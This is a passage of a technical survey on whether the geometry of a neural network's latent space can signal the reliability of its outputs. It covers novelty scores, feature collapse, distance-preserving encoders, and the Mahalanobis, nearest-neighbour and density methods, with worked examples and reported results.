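# Latent-space geometry as a signal of reliability in neural networks, and whether a decision loop can use it

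## What is a latent space, and what could its shape say about reliability?

A latent space is the space of all the internal descriptions that a neural network can produce for its inputs. A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that a chosen layer computes for an input is that input's latent vector, and the part of the network that produces it is the encoder. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, so we can ask how far apart two inputs lie, whether a new input falls among the training examples, and how close it is to a place where the output changes. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to use the answers to judge whether to trust a network's output for a particular input.

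Any claim about a network's latent space is a claim about a particular layer, because more than one layer can supply the latent vector. Openpilot, the driver-assistance software of the company Comma.ai, is an example. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*, rebuilt its planning network from scratch because Comma.ai had not released the training process or most of the data. Their version compresses two consecutive colour frames of 128 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers, to a vector of 1,024. A second stage of width 512 adds a memory of earlier frames, and the last layers turn that into five candidate paths for the car, each with 33 points and a confidence value. Either the 1,024 numbers or the 512 could serve as the latent vector, and nothing in the network marks one of them as the right choice. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with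 End-to-End Learning* (2017) makes the same point about PilotNet, a nine-layer steering network, where training the whole network at once leaves no hard boundary between the layers that extract features and the layers that control the wheel.

Two frames of the same empty lane, taken a moment apart, may differ in thousands of pixels. Their latent vectors should still lie close together, since the network has to plan nearly the same path for both. The straight-line distance between the vectors (1, 2) and (4, 6) is 5, and the same arithmetic works for vectors of 1,024 numbers. Other distance formulas exist, and the choice matters. A short distance indicates that the encoder treats two inputs alike, but it doesn't show whether the encoder should.

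### Support and stability

The support of a network is the region of latent space that its training data cover, and an output is supported if its latent vector lies in that region. Stability is how little the output, or the latent vector, changes when the input changes slightly or from one moment to the next. The two are easy to confuse because the output for a typical, easy input is both supported and stable.

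Suppose an encoder reduces every image to two numbers, x and y, and a final layer uses them to classify the image as "clear road" or "obstacle". The training images of clear road fill a disc of radius 2 around (−2, 0), and those of obstacles fill a disc of radius 2 around (2, 0). The discs touch at the origin, and the decision boundary, where the answer switches, is the vertical line x = 0. The last column below gives the confidence a standard classifier would output if the score for "obstacle" exceeded the score for "clear road" by x.

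| Latent vector | Distance to training data | Distance to boundary | Supported | Stable | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | 0 | 2 | yes | yes | 88% |
| (−0.1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | yes | no | 52% |
| (−30, 0) | 26 | 30 | no | yes | over 99.99% |
| (0.1, 40) | about 38 | 0.1 | no | no | 52% |

At (−0.1, 0), the network has had plenty of similar examples, but a slight nudge flips its answer. At (−30, 0), a slight nudge doesn't change the answer, but that answer is pure extrapolation because no training image tested the network's behaviour there.

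Versions of both awkward cases occur in real classifiers. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to produce images that classifiers labelled with near-certainty, although people mostly could not recognise anything in them. Their leading explanation is that a classifier divides the entire image space among its classes, so the region assigned to a class can be far larger than the region its training examples occupy. Whether such an image also lies far from the training examples in latent space depends on the encoder. For the supported but unstable case, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) infers from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to change the output, that most natural images lie near a decision boundary. Random noise, however, rarely changes the classification.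 The same image can therefore be stable under random noise but unstable under deliberate changes, so anyone measuring stability has to specify which changes are allowed.

*Geometric Stability* (2026) uses the term "geometric stability" to mean how consistent a representation's geometry is across different subsets of its coordinates. The term can be confusing because it describes a whole representation, not the answer to one input.

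### Novelty, failure and the AUROC

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source than the training data, such as a night-time image given to a network trained on daytime images. Such an input does not always cause an error. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) altered the camera images of OpenVLA, a network that turns images and a written instruction into robot actions, on five simulated tasks. A black rectangle over part of the image cut the robot's successes from 57 to 17 in 100 episodes. A colour shift produced no failures in 100 episodes, which is odd because the unaltered images produced 43.

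A novelty score measures how unusual a latent vector is compared with the training data, not whether the system is wrong. Computing it requires no examples of failure. A supervised probe is a small classifier trained on latent vectors to predict a labelled outcome, such as whether the robot is about to fail. It can predict failure directly, but it needs examples of failure to train on. Either score can be used by a monitor, a component that reads the score while the system runs and raises an alarm. The system itself runs in a decision loop, in which it repeatedly senses, chooses an action and acts.

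Most of the research grades scores by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the score ranks a random failure above a random success. For example, a driving network might steer wrongly on two stretches of road, with novelty scores of 7.1 and 3.0, and correctly on four others, with scores of 4.2, 2.5, 1.8 and 1.1. Two failures and four successes make eight pairs. The failure at 7.1 scores higher than all four successes, and the failure at 3.0 scores higher than three of them. Seven of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

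The AUROC does not reflect how rare failures are. If each of the four good stretches occurred a hundred times, the AUROC would still be 0.875, but an alarm sensitive enough to catch both failures would also go off on a hundred good stretches instead of one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warned that the AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size, and the OpenVLA experiment shows why. A supervised probe on one of the network's middle layers reached an AUROC of 0.972 at picking out the steps shortly before a failure. A score based only on the network's outputs, which measured how much its actions disagreed when the image jittered slightly, reached 0.496. Yet even with a threshold that only 5% of the scores from unaltered images exceeded, the probe set off 3.32 separate warnings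 per episode on those same images. The 0.972 is also a favorable estimate, because Mahato and Ren fitted and tested the probe on episodes with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. On failures under camera jitter, which the probe had not been trained on, its AUROC was 0.689.

### Why the output's own confidence was not enough

A classifier's last step, the softmax, converts the class scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The largest of these is taken as the network's confidence and looks like a reliability estimate. But in the table above, it depends only on the distance to the boundary, so the point with no training data near it gets the highest confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the same problem occurs in networks built from ReLU units, which leave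 positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. Almost any input, multiplied by a larger and larger factor, ends up in one region that stretches to infinity. There the top class's lead grows in proportion to the factor, so the softmax confidence approaches 100%. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, but a digit classifier in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments still gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

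That makes confidence a poor probability, but it can still rank answers fairly well. In the same experiments, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits, and 0.93 and 0.87 on two harder sets of images. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that low-dimensional sketches mislead because they are so simple. A deep network filters its input for features that matter to the task, and its confidence reflects both how strongly those features appear and how familiar their combination is. An unfamiliar image can score low on either. Confidence is therefore a strong baseline for any signal from latent space, and it requires no extra computation.

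### Two early attempts

The idea of looking inside the network began with early work on self-driving vehicles. In 1992 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University was training small networks to steer a test vehicle, the Navlab, from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. The hidden layer had far fewer units than the image had pixels, so it could not record everything, and training led it to encode features that recurred in the training images, such as road edges and lane markers. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau added a second set of outputs and trained them to rebuild the input image from the hidden layer. The rebuilt image resembles the real one on a familiar road, but at a fork or on a road with an extra lane, the hidden layer cannot encode what is new and the reconstruction is inaccurate.

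Pomerleau measured the correlation ρ between the pixels of the input image and its reconstruction, which ignores differences in overall brightness and contrast. He used 1 − ρ as the reconstruction error, which would now be called a novelty score. He compared it with the steering error, the gap between the network's choice of curve and a human driver's, as the vehicle drove a quarter of a mile along a one-lane path that widened into a two-lane street. The two errors had a correlation of 0.92. This is high, but it comes from a single stretch of road, and much of it may be due to the change from one lane to two, which raised both errors.

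The Navlab used this method to choose between two networks, one trained for one-lane roads and the other for two-lane roads. It ran both at once and steered by whichever rebuilt its input better, driving on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. Because each network's error is meaningful by itself, the system can also detect when none of its networks suits the road. It drove faster when reconstruction was good, and took a sudden rise in error near a mapped intersection as a sign that it had reached the intersection. Pomerleau acknowledged that the method works because the hidden layer is small and the training narrow. The journal version, *Reliability Estimation for Neural Network Based Autonomous Driving* (1994), likewise limits the claim to "a restricted class" of networks.

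In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel returned to reconstruction by attaching a decoder to a speech recogniser. On top of it they added a few layers, which they trained to tell clean recordings from artificially noisy ones. On new kinds of background noise and on Chinese speech, this detector raised the average AUROC for spotting the unusual recordings to 0.97, from 0.80 with softmax confidence. But the noise it detected so well had barely hurt the recogniser, whose error rate rose from 29.7% to 30.4%.

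*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) measures support more directly. Its method runs a new input through the network and, at every layer, finds the 75 training examples whose latent vectors lie closest. For each possible label, it then counts the neighbours across all layers that carry a different label. In a network with three layers there are 225 neighbours, so if 200 of them are labelled "7", the count for "7" is 25. To judge whether 25 is high, the method makes the same count for several hundred held-out labelled images, using their true labels. The label's score is the fraction of these images with a count at least as high, so "7" scores 0.8 if 80% of them have counts of 25 or more, and 0.02 if only 2% do. The method predicts the label with the highest score and reports that score as the prediction's credibility.

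Accuracy hardly changed, and credibility fell, as it should, on inputs unlike the training data. When a network trained on handwritten digits received letters, its softmax confidence averaged 33% and its credibility 6%. When a network trained on house numbers received photographs of animals and objects, the averages were 52% and 15%. These averages somewhat overstate how well low credibility identifies unfamiliar inputs, because in the house-number test, credibility also spread over its whole range for ordinary test images.

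A more basic gap is that the method counts labels and ignores how far away the neighbours are. In the two-class sketch, the point at (−30, 0) would get the highest possible score because its 75 nearest neighbours are all labelled "clear road", while the point at (−0.1, 0), which is surrounded by data, could easily have neighbours from both classes. At any single layer, then, the count can measure closeness to a boundary more than support. In practice, using several layers compensates for this, since an odd input may have neighbours of one class early in the network and of another class later. An attacker can target that as well. Papernot and McDaniel changed the method's answer for 70% of the house numbers they tried by pushing an image's first-layer vector towards that of an image from another class, though many of the altered images had become ambiguous to people too.

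Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, compare such a check to admission control in computer security because the system decides whether to accept an input and its predicted label before anything relies on them. A classifier can easily refuse an input, but a vehicle moving at 30 miles per hour has to do something else instead. The Navlab slowed down or switched networks.

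This raises two questions, and a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the other. Does the geometry of latent space carry information about whether an output is right, beyond what the output and its confidence already provide? And can a system act on that information in time, when its responses to the signal help determine which inputs come next?

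## Why should a position in latent space predict whether an output is right?

The case for judging reliability from latent space assumes that training constrains a network's outputs only near the training data, and that the encoder preserves the differences between inputs that matter for the output. If both assumptions hold, a latent vector far from all the training vectors comes from an input unlike anything in the training data, and training has not constrained the network's output for it. Distance therefore indicates a lack of evidence about the output, which can still be right, either by luck or because the pattern the network learned continues past the data.

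### What training leaves open

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the training examples. Those weights also determine its outputs for inputs far from the training data, where training didn't measure the error, so two networks can fit the data equally well and disagree elsewhere. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) reports that, among classifiers trained on the same data, one could be very sure about an unfamiliar input and another very unsure. Agreement between networks wouldn't be strong evidence that they were right, either. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes several networks trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They all drew nearly the same diagonal line and were confident almost everywhere away from it, including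 far from the data.

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) works out what a classifier should output where it has no evidence. It looks for the probabilities with the smallest worst-case loss, assuming that the true labels follow the pattern in the data inside the training domain but could be anything outside it. Suppose there are two labels, and the loss is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the truth. If the second label is the true one, a prediction of 90% and 10% has a loss of 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. A prediction of 50% and 50% has a loss of 0.5 whichever label is true, and no other prediction has a better worst case.

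The best strategy is to average the learned probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, weighting the learned ones by the chance that the input is inside the training domain. If that chance is 30% and the learned probability of "obstacle" is 98%, the classifier should output 0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 50%, or about 64%. This requires an estimate of whether the input belongs to the training domain, so Liu and colleagues conclude that a good uncertainty estimate has to reflect distance from the training data. They acknowledge that the result is conservative. A pickup truck may be outside the domain of a network that has only seen other trucks, but "truck" is still a sensible answer.

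### Feature collapse

The premise about the encoder is less certain, because a classifier can often discard information without losing accuracy. Suppose an encoder keeps only the first of two input coordinates, so that h(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 50) both get the latent vector 1, so any score computed from the latent vector must be the same for both, whether it is a distance, a density or the output of a supervised probe. A better formula or more training data for the score can't separate them, though using an earlier layer or the input itself could. This is an example of feature collapse, in which an encoder maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same latent vector. Feature collapse can also affect world models, which predict how latent vectors will change after given actions.

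Van Amersfoort and colleagues use a similar example to show why ordinary training allows it. Both coordinates of the training inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the label depends only on the sign of x₁, apart from a little noise. The most accurate classifier ignores x₂, so it treats (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0), even though an x₂ of 1000 is a thousand standard deviations from the mean. Whether this is a mistake depends on what x₂ is. A wildly abnormal value deserves attention if the coordinates are medical measurements, but can be ignored if x₂ is the surface temperature of a distant planet. The training data alone can't be used to tell which case applies, because x₂ made no difference to the label in either.

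*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) examines encoders trained together with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. The usual training objective for such a pair directly encourages the encoder to collapse its inputs, so unfamiliar inputs can land among familiar ones, where the Gaussian process has low uncertainty. The paper proposes a more constrained version of this model, called DUE.

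### Training an encoder to preserve distance

The usual remedy is to require that the encoder h roughly preserve distances:

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

for every pair of inputs x and x′, with constants 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂. Here d is the distance between the inputs, and the middle term is the distance between their latent vectors. An encoder that satisfies both inequalities is bi-Lipschitz.

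The upper bound ensures that a latent vector far from the training vectors comes from an input far from the training inputs, so an alarm indicates a distant input. The lower bound prevents a distant input from landing among the training vectors, where it would raise no alarm. The encoder that keeps only x₁ satisfies the upper bound with L₂ = 1 but has no lower bound. It maps the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 50), which are 50 apart, to the same latent vector, so L₁ would have to be 0.

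Van Amersfoort and colleagues pursue this condition with a gradient penalty. Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), gives each class a centre and a confidence that falls from 1 towards 0 as the latent vector moves away from that centre. During training, it adds the penalty λ(‖∇S‖² − 1)² to the loss, where S is the sum of the confidences, ∇S is its gradient with respect to the input, and λ sets the penalty's strength. This discourages gradients that are too small or too large. A one-sided penalty, which only discourages large gradients, left the network confident far from the crescents, which makes sense because the penalty is zero for a constant function.

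DUQ was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested on whether its score could tell new photographs from images of house numbers. The penalty raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 but lowered accuracy on the photographs from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary softmax network reached an AUROC of 0.906, better than DUQ without the penalty. When DUQ was trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, a light penalty raised the AUROC only from 0.948 to 0.955, and strong ones lowered it to about 0.93. These AUROCs measure how well the score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, not wrong answers from right ones.

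Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative, because the penalty does not control sensitivity in directions at right angles to the gradient. For example, the encoder that keeps only x₁ has gradient (1, 0), which has length 1, so a two-sided penalty on its output would be zero even though x₂ has been lost. The penalty also made each pass through the training data almost four times slower. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ at first failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. The paper attributes this to the gradient penalty and uses spectral normalisation instead.

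Liu and colleagues also use spectral normalisation, in their spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). SNGP relies on residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that a block computes x + g(x) instead of g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most α < 1, it can cancel at most a fraction α of the difference between two inputs, so the block multiplies their distance by between 1 − α and 1 + α. For a chain of n blocks, the bounds are (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ. With ten blocks and α = 0.1, they are 0.35 and 2.6. With α = 0.5, they are 0.001 and 58, so distances can collapse almost completely.

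The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. At each training step, spectral normalisation estimates this factor and shrinks the matrix if the factor exceeds a chosen limit. SNGP then replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, so that the class probabilities become more equal as the latent vector moves away from the training vectors. On the two crescents, the network needed both changes, because with only one it still gave confident predictions in places far from the data.

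The theorem behind the method doesn't cover most networks used in practice. It assumes that the latent vector has as many dimensions as the input, but most encoders compress. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that compression rules out strictly preserving distance. They also treat the limit on the spectral norm as a setting to tune. Mukhoti and colleagues set it to 3 in one experiment, which is far too high for the theorem to provide a lower bound. A small α is sufficient but not necessary for preserving distance, so the encoder might still do so, though without a guarantee.

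Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether the special output layers of DUQ and SNGP were needed. Their method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fits a multidimensional bell curve to each class's latent vectors and treats low density as a sign of novelty. In a test of CIFAR-10 against house numbers, DDU had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.937 for DUQ and 0.940 for SNGP. A plain network scored by its softmax entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probabilities, reached 0.944, and a group of five networks reached 0.977. In a harder test, with ImageNet classifiers and difficult unfamiliar images, DDU's best result was 0.632, while softmax entropy on the same kind of network was close to guessing, at 0.504. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, still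 includes DUQ and DDU.

### Does preserving distance explain the gains?

The SNGP paper, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), left open whether the bi-Lipschitz condition was enough to explain why such methods succeed. Mukhoti and colleagues provided some evidence by removing spectral normalisation (SN) from DDU, and they also tried VGG-16, an older design without residual connections. The table gives the AUROC of the density score.

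| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Residual network, no SN | Residual network, SN | VGG-16, no SN | VGG-16, SN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.961 | 0.979 | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.866 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.868 | 0.866 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.781 | 0.831 | 0.743 | 0.741 |

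Spectral normalisation made a clear difference to the residual network in the last row, but little or no difference in the other rows. The residual network beat VGG-16 throughout, and Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that its residual connections matter more than spectral normalisation. But the comparison can't show that the connections caused the gap, because the two networks differ in other ways too, and VGG-16 is the worse classifier, with 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 96.0%.

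Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, tested the constraints more directly, using DUE and another single-pass method. The bi-Lipschitz constraint reduced feature collapse in toy problems, mostly through the residual connections. It improved the detection of unfamiliar images for networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but not significantly for those trained on CIFAR-100 or medical images. It also made networks less accurate on altered versions of their training images. For example, forcing a digit classifier to encode colour, which is irrelevant to identifying the digit, hurt its accuracy on coloured digits. Training the encoder to support reconstruction of its input, as Pomerleau had done, did not prevent collapse.

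Starting with a better encoder helped more. DUE's average detection score on CIFAR-100 rose from 80.0 to 90.2 out of 100 when Charpentier and colleagues pretrained its encoder on ImageNet.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that the strength of some constraints correlated only weakly with how well a method detected unfamiliar inputs. It also correlated weakly with calibration, meaning how closely the uncertainty tracked the network's performance as its inputs changed. Many of the methods were poorly calibrated under such changes even when they detected unfamiliar inputs well. The poor calibration is more worrying for reliability, because a detector can separate two sets of images without showing which answers are right.

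Other results are more favourable to the constraint. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds the two bounds into the network instead of encouraging them during training. Adding this to DUQ improved both accuracy on clothing images and detection of digits and letters. But *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) relaxes the constraint, learns a set of prototypes instead, and reports better results than earlier single-pass methods. An encoder evidently has to be sensitive to unfamiliar features, but none of these experiments shows that the scores work because distance is preserved, and preserving distance is clearly not the only way to improve them.

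One likely reason is that the methods preserve the wrong distance. Liu and colleagues' theory assumes a distance that reflects meaningful differences between inputs. Postels and colleagues point out that such a distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Spectral normalisation uses the ordinary straight-line distance, which for images measures differences between pixels. An encoder that preserved this distance would treat a passing cloud that alters nearly every pixel as a bigger change than a distant pedestrian who may alter a few dozen.

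### Density depends on the coordinates

Even an encoder that loses no information can distort a novelty score. Suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let z = x². No information is lost, since x = √z. The points x = 0.1 and x = 0.9 are equally typical, because the density of x is 1 throughout. But the density of z is 1/(2√z), which is 5 at the first point (z = 0.01) and about 0.56 at the second (z = 0.81). A score based on the density of z would therefore rate the second point as one-ninth as typical as the first. This happens because squaring packs small values together and spreads large ones apart. The 1% of the data with x between 0.10 and 0.11 falls in an interval of z of width 0.0021, while the 1% between 0.90 and 0.91 is spread over a width of 0.0181.

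In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) turn this into a general argument. An invertible change of coordinates does not change the object that an input describes, so with unlimited data it shouldn't change whether the object counts as an anomaly. Density scores violate this principle because, for nearly any ranking of the inputs, there is an invertible change of coordinates whose densities produce that ranking. One construction keeps every coordinate except the last, which it stretches or compresses until the density at each point matches the desired score.

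Forcing the latent vectors to follow a known distribution, such as a standard bell curve, does not guarantee that anomalies will have lower density than normal points. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can leave the overall distribution unchanged while swapping the densities of a normal point and an anomaly. The result also applies to encoders that keep only relevant information. It shows that such swaps are possible even with a perfect density estimate, but not that trained encoders produce them.

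A bi-Lipschitz encoder can distort densities much more than distances. If it multiplies every distance by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, the ratio of two distances can change by a factor of at most 1.22. But density depends on volume, so the distortions multiply across dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the ratio of two densities could change by a factor of (1.1/0.9)¹⁰⁰, or about 500 million.

Support in the strict sense does not have this problem. If the data filled a region with a sharp edge, an invertible change of coordinates would move the region, but no point would enter or leave it. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real data have such edges, because even slight random noise can give every possible image a density above zero. With a finite set of examples, someone still has to choose a distance to decide where the region ends.

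Le Lan and Dinh suggest dividing the density of the data by a background density that describes where anomalies are likely to fall. A change of coordinates then multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. In the example, a background that is uniform in x gives a ratio of 1 at both points, in both x and z coordinates. The drawback is that the method requires an explicit guess about the anomalies.

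Another reply is to measure latent distance through a decoder g, a network that turns latent vectors back into inputs. The length of a small step in latent space is then the distance the decoded input moves. If J is the matrix of the decoder's rates of change at z, a small step dz has length ‖J dz‖ = √(dzᵀJᵀJ dz). The matrix JᵀJ is called the pullback metric. In the example, the decoder x = √z has slope 5 at z = 0.01 and about 0.56 at z = 0.81. Dividing the density of z by the slope gives 1 at both points, so the false difference disappears.

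This protects a score from arbitrary latent coordinates, but it still requires choosing a distance in the input space, and pixel distance is no more meaningful than before. It also can't undo feature collapse, since a decoder that receives the same latent vector for (1, 0) and (1, 50) returns the same output for both. Many classifiers and controllers have no decoder. Where one exists, training constrains its slopes only near the data, so they are least reliable far from the data, where a novelty score most needs them.

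### When the argument holds

The argument from support works only if three conditions hold. The encoder must separate inputs wherever the right output might differ from what the training data suggest. It can merge other inputs, and the coloured digits indicate that it often should. The distance or background density must be chosen from knowledge of the task, so that inputs counted as close usually have the same right output. The training data must also be dense enough, by that measure, for closeness to count as evidence.

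Under these conditions, a distant latent vector indicates that the output is unsupported. To predict that the output is wrong, we must also assume that the network makes more errors where training has not constrained it. This has to be measured for each network and each kind of unfamiliar input, and distance scores sometimes fail to predict errors. A nearby latent vector doesn't guarantee a right answer either, because a familiar input can still be ambiguous.

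## How is distance from the training data measured?

Most novelty scores leave the trained network unchanged. An engineer first runs the training examples through the network and records the latent vectors at one layer, usually the last one before the class scores. The score then measures how far a new input's vector lies from those vectors, or from a statistical summary of them.

### Three scores

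Latent vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, but straight-line distance doesn't account for this. The Mahalanobis distance does, by measuring distance in standard deviations. Suppose the training vectors have mean (0, 0), and their two coordinates vary independently with variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a straight-line distance of 2 from the mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance is x²/4 + y²/0.25, which is 1 for (2, 0) and 16 for (0, 2), so the distances are 1 and 4 standard deviations. This makes (0, 2) a very rare point for this data, while (2, 0) is unremarkable.

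A classifier's latent vectors form a cluster for each class, so Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 to measure the distance to the nearest class mean. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set out the calculation. For each class c, average the latent vectors h(x) of its training examples to get the mean μ_c. Then subtract from every training vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. The score of a new input x is

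M(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c),

the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to any class mean. An invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't affect it, because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors. If we double the second coordinate in the example, its variance becomes 1 and the point (0, 2) moves to (0, 4), which still scores 16. A nonlinear change, such as squaring, can still alter the ranking.

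Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid assuming any particular shape for the clusters. They normalise each latent vector, dividing it by its length so that every vector has length 1, and store the results for the whole training set. A new input's score is the distance from its own normalised vector z to the k-th nearest stored vector:

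r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖, where z = h(x)/‖h(x)‖.

Unlike Papernot and McDaniel's neighbour count, this score uses distances and ignores labels. With k = 1, a single odd training image makes everything near it look familiar. If k exceeds the size of a cluster, even a typical member's k-th neighbour lies in another cluster. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and 200 for CIFAR-100, which has 500.

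A Gaussian mixture gives each class its own covariance matrix Σ_c. It models the density of latent vectors as

p(h) = Σ_c π_c N(h; μ_c, Σ_c),

where the sum runs over the classes, π_c is the share of training examples in class c, and N is the density of a multidimensional bell curve. The score is −log p(h), the negative log likelihood. DDU uses this score. If all classes have the same share and covariance, and one class dominates the sum, the score is half the Mahalanobis score plus a constant, so the two rank inputs identically.

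Mahalanobis distance and Gaussian mixture density can rank points differently when some classes are more spread out than others. Suppose there is a single coordinate and two equally common, well-separated Gaussian classes, with variances 0.01 and 1. A point one standard deviation from its class mean has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1 in either class. But the class density at such a point is 2.42 in the tight class and only 0.242 in the wide one, so the point in the wide class has the lower mixture density and counts as more novel.

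The mixture also needs far more data. In 1,024 dimensions, the covariance matrix of a class has no inverse unless the class has more than 1,024 examples, and the standard ImageNet training set has at most 1,300 for each of its 1,000 classes. Müller and Hein report that nobody had yet made Gaussian mixtures work at this scale without changing how the network is trained. Shrinkage can help by blending each estimated matrix with a simpler one that always has an inverse. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) added a per-class score of this kind to a Mahalanobis score with a shared matrix, but the AUROC rose by only 0.002 to 0.009 on images similar to ImageNet's classes.

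The table compares storage for an ImageNet classifier with latent vectors of 1,024 numbers, at four bytes per number.

| Score | What the monitor stores | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 1,000 means and one matrix | about 8 MB |
| k-th nearest neighbour | about 1.28 million training vectors | about 5 GB |
| Gaussian mixture | 1,000 means and 1,000 matrices | about 4 GB |

The Mahalanobis score takes about two million multiplications per image, which is negligible compared with the billions in one pass through a typical classifier. Comparing a vector with every training vector takes over a billion multiplications. Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search can find neighbours in milliseconds even among billions of images, so memory is often a tighter limit than computation on a vehicle or robot.

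### The bell curves fit poorly

Sun and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption with the Henze–Zirkler test, which measures how far a sample departs from a multidimensional bell curve. The test rejected the assumption for every class at the 5% significance level. But with thousands of examples, the test can detect departures too small to matter, so the rejection alone doesn't show that the Mahalanobis score performs worse.

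Müller and Hein found that the lengths of the vectors depart from a bell curve in a way that does matter. If a class followed a bell curve in a thousand dimensions, its vectors would have nearly equal lengths, because the fluctuations of so many coordinates mostly cancel out. In SwinV2-B, a strong ImageNet classifier, the lengths varied much more, both within and between classes. Short vectors received low novelty scores whether or not the image was familiar. When Müller and Hein halved the lengths of all the unfamiliar images' vectors, every one of those images scored as familiar, and the same happened when they shrank the vectors to zero.

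Mahalanobis++ normalises the length of every vector before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the score. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of unfamiliar images, this lowered the average false acceptance rate from 42.5% to 34.9%. The false acceptance rate is the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold lets 95% of the familiar ones through. SwinV2-B's rate fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 classifiers, and two of the three exceptions came from a training recipe that already produced vectors of similar length.

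Normalisation can also hide novelty. In the two-class sketch, the unsupported point (−30, 0) and the centre of the "clear road" class at (−2, 0) both become (−1, 0), so any normalised score would rate the point as perfectly typical. The results for the 41 classifiers indicate only that length made the score worse overall on these images.

Studies disagree on whether nearest-neighbour scores outperform Mahalanobis scores. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Sun and colleagues reported an average false acceptance rate of 29.2% for their nearest-neighbour score and 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score, but only the nearest-neighbour score used normalised vectors. When both scores used normalised vectors, on a network trained to give images of the same class similar vectors, the rates were 11.1% and 16.5%. Across Müller and Hein's 44 classifiers, however, the nearest-neighbour score averaged 48.9%, worse than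 even the unnormalised Mahalanobis score.

### Why distances lose contrast in high dimensions

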